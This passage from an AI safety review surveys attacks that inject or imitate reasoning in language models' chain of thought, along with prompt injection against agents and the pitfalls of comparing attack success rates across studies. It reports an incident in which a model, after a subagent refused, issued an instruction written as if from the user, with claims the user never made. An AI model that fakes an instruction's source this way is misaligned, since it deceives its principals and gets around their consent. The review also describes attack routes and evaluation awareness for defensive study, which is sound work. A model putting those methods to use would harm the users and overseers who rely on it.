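Every opening supplied in RECAP's training was wrong, so a model could earn high rewards partly by rejecting whatever reasoning it was given, without judging it. But the other half of the harmful and harmless requests came without openings, so the model also had to rely on its own reasoning, and the late reconsiderations are some evidence that it did not simply reject every opening by reflex. A better test would give a RECAP-trained model a sound opening from a stronger model and check whether it still benefits,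 as models without RECAP training do. Peng and colleagues report no such test. This matters in practice because some systems pass partly finished reasoning from one model to another.

Extending the method to mathematics raises a related problem. A model clearly should reject an unsafe opening in its response to a harmful request, but a flawed start to a proof may contain an idea worth keeping, and different lines of reasoning can lead to the same correct answer. Peng and colleagues leave open how to choose flawed mathematical reasoning that would teach a model to correct errors without discarding good work.

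## How widely does the weakness apply?

RECAP's results, like much of the other evidence, come from small open models, in its case two distilled models and Qwen3-4B. The table groups the main experiments by model and shows how outside text reached each model. "Training" means how the developer taught the model to reason. The Claude row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

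| Model | Released | Weights | Training | Route | Task | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B to 70B | January 2025 | Open | Distilled | Injected reasoning | Harmful requests, mathematics, science, logic, programming | Peng and colleagues; von Recum's team; Yang and colleagues; Li and Goyal |
| Qwen3-4B | August 2025 | Open | Not fully disclosed | Injected reasoning | Harmful requests, overrefusal | Peng and colleagues |
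| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | Open | Reinforcement | Injected reasoning | Mathematics, science, logic | von Recum's team; Li and Goyal |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B | 2025 | Open | Mainly reinforcement | Injected reasoning | Harmless lists | Hao and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b and 120b | August 2025 | Open | Reinforcement | Imitated reasoning, in a user message or tool output | Harmful requests, theft of a file by an agent | Ye and colleagues |
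| o4-mini, GPT-5 family | April and August 2025 | Closed | Reinforcement | Imitated reasoning, in a user message or tool output | Harmful requests, theft of a file by an agent | Ye and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Closed | Includes reinforcement | Injected turns, sometimes with injected reasoning | Simulated misuse and agent work | Anthropic |

The evidence for the weakness is strongest when reasoning is injected into open models solving problems with a checkable answer. Several teams tested this independently with different kinds of altered text. They disagree about how often models recover, but each team found conditions in which the altered text changed answers.

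Most of the table's evidence on injected reasoning with harmful requests comes from one team and one family of distilled models. Peng's team applied ordinary reinforcement learning to two of those models, which reduced the failures without ending them, but these were small experimental versions. Only the Claude row covers injected reasoning with harmful requests in a large model aligned by its developer, and that test mixed the injected reasoning with other injected text.

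The evidence on imitated reasoning has a different gap, because all six models Ye's team tested came from OpenAI. They were deployed models with strong safety training, and some were closed. The two gpt-oss models could help connect the two bodies of evidence, since they went through a developer's full safety training and anyone can write into their chain of thought.

Every open model in the table dates from 2025, and developers have released newer generations since. The findings may still apply, because known weaknesses can persist. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request when asked plainly, but a publicly shared bypass for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, also worked on it unchanged. The test didn't isolate attacks on the chain of thought, so it doesn't show whether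 that weakness persisted.

### Why closed models are harder to study

To measure the effect of altered reasoning, a researcher needs to insert text into the chain of thought, read what the model writes next, and compare the output with that of an unaltered run. Anyone with enough hardware can do this with an open model. Outsiders can't write in the chain of thought of most closed models or read it in full.

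Newer Claude models reject prefills, although Peng and colleagues describe prefilling the chain of thought as widely supported by commercial APIs, citing Anthropic's documentation from 2025. This restriction protects people from attackers but also prevents independent researchers from repeating the most informative experiment.

A refusal is hard to interpret without the model's chain of thought. The model may have detected flawed reasoning and rejected it, or it may never have treated the planted text as its own. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist planted text. It may identify where the text came from, which should work whatever the wording, or it may detect an attack similar to those in its training, which may fail against a new one. Either can produce a refusal, so a low success rate for known attacks doesn't show which one a model relies on.

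Hosted services also combine several models. When a request to Fable 5.1 triggers certain safety classifiers, an older Claude model answers instead. In one test of commands planted in coding tasks, attacks aimed at Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.26% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.8 had handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

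Zero failures in 369 requests is encouraging, but it is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.8%. The classifier also didn't select requests at random, so the attacks that reached Fable 5.1 may have been easier to resist.

### What tests of current models measured

Developers can test their own models in ways that outsiders can't. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran an automated audit with about 4,100 sessions per model. In each session, an investigator model put the tested model in a simulated situation and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and a judge model scored the result on several dozen measures.

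One of these measures is susceptibility to full-turn prefills, in which the investigator adds harmful messages to the conversation as if the tested model had written them. The judge then scores how badly the model behaves. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Claude Opus 5, but less susceptible than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In some sessions the investigator also wrote part of the model's reasoning, which customers can't do.

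These results suggest that a recent closed model can still be influenced by text falsely presented as its own, but they don't show how much of the effect comes from injected reasoning, because the score combines sessions with and without it. The investigator also supplied complete turns, which Anthropic considers less powerful than leaving an unfinished turn for the model to complete. The scores depend on the mix of scenarios, so Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models, not to estimate how often a failure would occur in practice.

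General improvements in alignment don't always reduce this susceptibility. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but Anthropic reported that it was slightly more susceptible to prefills.

Anthropic's card also reports tests of commands planted in material that an agent reads. The company Gray Swan built one of these tests from 1,804 attacks that people submitted in public competitions, choosing those that worked across many models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

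| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, the best result after 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most fell between 24% and 53%. This is good evidence that Claude models resist many known attacks of this kind. But the figures combine attacks that imitate reasoning with other attacks, so they don't measure how well a model resists imitated reasoning.

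Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists sections in the system card on prompt injection and another automated audit. The evaluation group METR (2026) independently tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but studied its ability to do AI research, not whether outside text can steer its reasoning.

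The newer model's audit is also harder to interpret because the model often seems to know that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's measurements of this. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 35% of those for Mythos 5.1, a review of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

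Test awareness could matter more in tests that use injected text than in most others. A model that detects words it wouldn't have written may infer that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would during a real attack. A good score might then reflect the model's ability to spot tests as well as its resistance to bad reasoning.

Results for Claude don't show whether the weakness also affects GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Their developers use different training methods and safeguards, and a model's resistance may depend on either.

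### Agents and corrupted judgements

Most of the safety experiments test whether a model gives a harmful answer it should have refused. Altered reasoning can also cause harm when there is nothing to refuse. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) found that false decision criteria planted in the material a model is assessing can corrupt its judgement without changing its assigned task. A monitor that checks only for harmful content or an abandoned task could miss this kind of error.

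An attack can do more harm when the model is an agent that reads untrusted material. In a chat, an attacker who wants harmful information has to ask for it and then use the answer. An agent may have access to someone else's files and accounts, and it can send a message or delete data before anyone has read its final answer. In Ye's experiment, for example, imitated reasoning led the agents to send out a private file.

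The attacker also doesn't need to choose a victim. Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden command that goes to a thousand inboxes and can affect any agent that summarises one of those inboxes. If such an email works on only 0.1% of the agents that read it, and 10,000 agents read it, ten will follow the command on average. Many of the agents may run on the same model, so the successes could cluster, but the average stays the same.

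Agents increasingly give work to other agents, which makes it harder to know where an instruction came from. Anthropic found an example while monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. A subagent, which handles part of a job, refused to post a code review because the request came from another agent and the user hadn't directly consented. Fable 5.1 then tried to start a new subagent with an instruction written as if from the user, including claims the user had never made.

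A safeguard blocked the command, and Anthropic found behaviour of this general kind in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The incident shows that a message can be labelled with the wrong source even when no outsider is involved, though it wasn't an attack on the chain of thought. A subagent that followed role labels perfectly would still be misled if another agent supplied the wrong label.

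Protections around the model can greatly reduce these risks. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 simulated browser environments, with ten attempts in each. Attacks succeeded 2.64% of the time without added protections, and none succeeded when a system checked both the model's inputs and its actions. But Anthropic had developed the attacks against an older model, so the test doesn't show how well the protections would work against an attacker who adapted to them.

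### Why success rates from different papers can't be ranked

An attack success rate depends on how researchers ran the test as well as on the attack and the model. Comparing the 60% average for imitated reasoning with the success rates in other papers therefore does not, by itself, show which attack is stronger or which model is safer.

The results differ partly because the studies judge answers differently. For example, Yong and Bach set a low threshold for harm, while Lyu searches for stock refusal phrases, so they could reach opposite verdicts on the same answer. The requests also differ. Some ask plainly for something harmful, while others hide their purpose or have legitimate uses.

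Baselines matter because a weak model may give many unsafe answers without an attack. A better measure of what the attack adds is

effect = success rate with the attack − success rate without it

In Peng's experiment, unsafe openings raised the distilled 7B model's rate of unsafe answers by about 15 percentage points, from 64.1% to 79.2%. They raised the 32B model's rate by about 37 points, from 27.8% to 64.9%. The openings changed the 32B model's behaviour far more, but the 7B model looks worse if a paper reports only the rates under attack.

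The number of attempts can change the success rate just as much. In the coding test with a 9.26% success rate per attempt, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 31 of them (78%). If every attempt had had the same independent 9.26% chance, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in all 40 scenarios. Every attempt failed in nine of them, so some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, which the average doesn't show.

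A stronger attacker can even reverse the models' ranking. Gray Swan ran this coding test with two automated attackers trained on the same 40 scenarios, the second for longer and on a wider range of attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' reasoning on and without the extra filter for planted commands.

| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
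| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Opus 5 had the second-lowest attack success rate with the first attacker and the highest with the second. Neither column realistically estimates everyday risk, because both attackers had trained on the test scenarios and could try each one 200 times. In every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in the second column, the older model was answering in its place. Still, two papers that each used only one of these attackers would have reached opposite conclusions about whether Opus 5 was safer than Fable 5.1.

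A small change in settings can also hide a large difference in attack success. Anthropic reports that some earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had run with reasoning on because the default had changed. In the corrected tests, the stronger attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 40.30% of attempts without reasoning and 19.47% with it.

A fair ranking needs the same requests, judge and number of attempts for every model, and similar effort from attackers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of four leading models under identical conditions, with estimates of what it would cost to get each one to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) costing less than an estimated $14,000 for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Cost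 estimates are easier to compare than success rates because they account for the attacker's effort. But this comparison covers jailbreaks in general, so a model that ranks well could still be vulnerable to attacks on its chain of thought.
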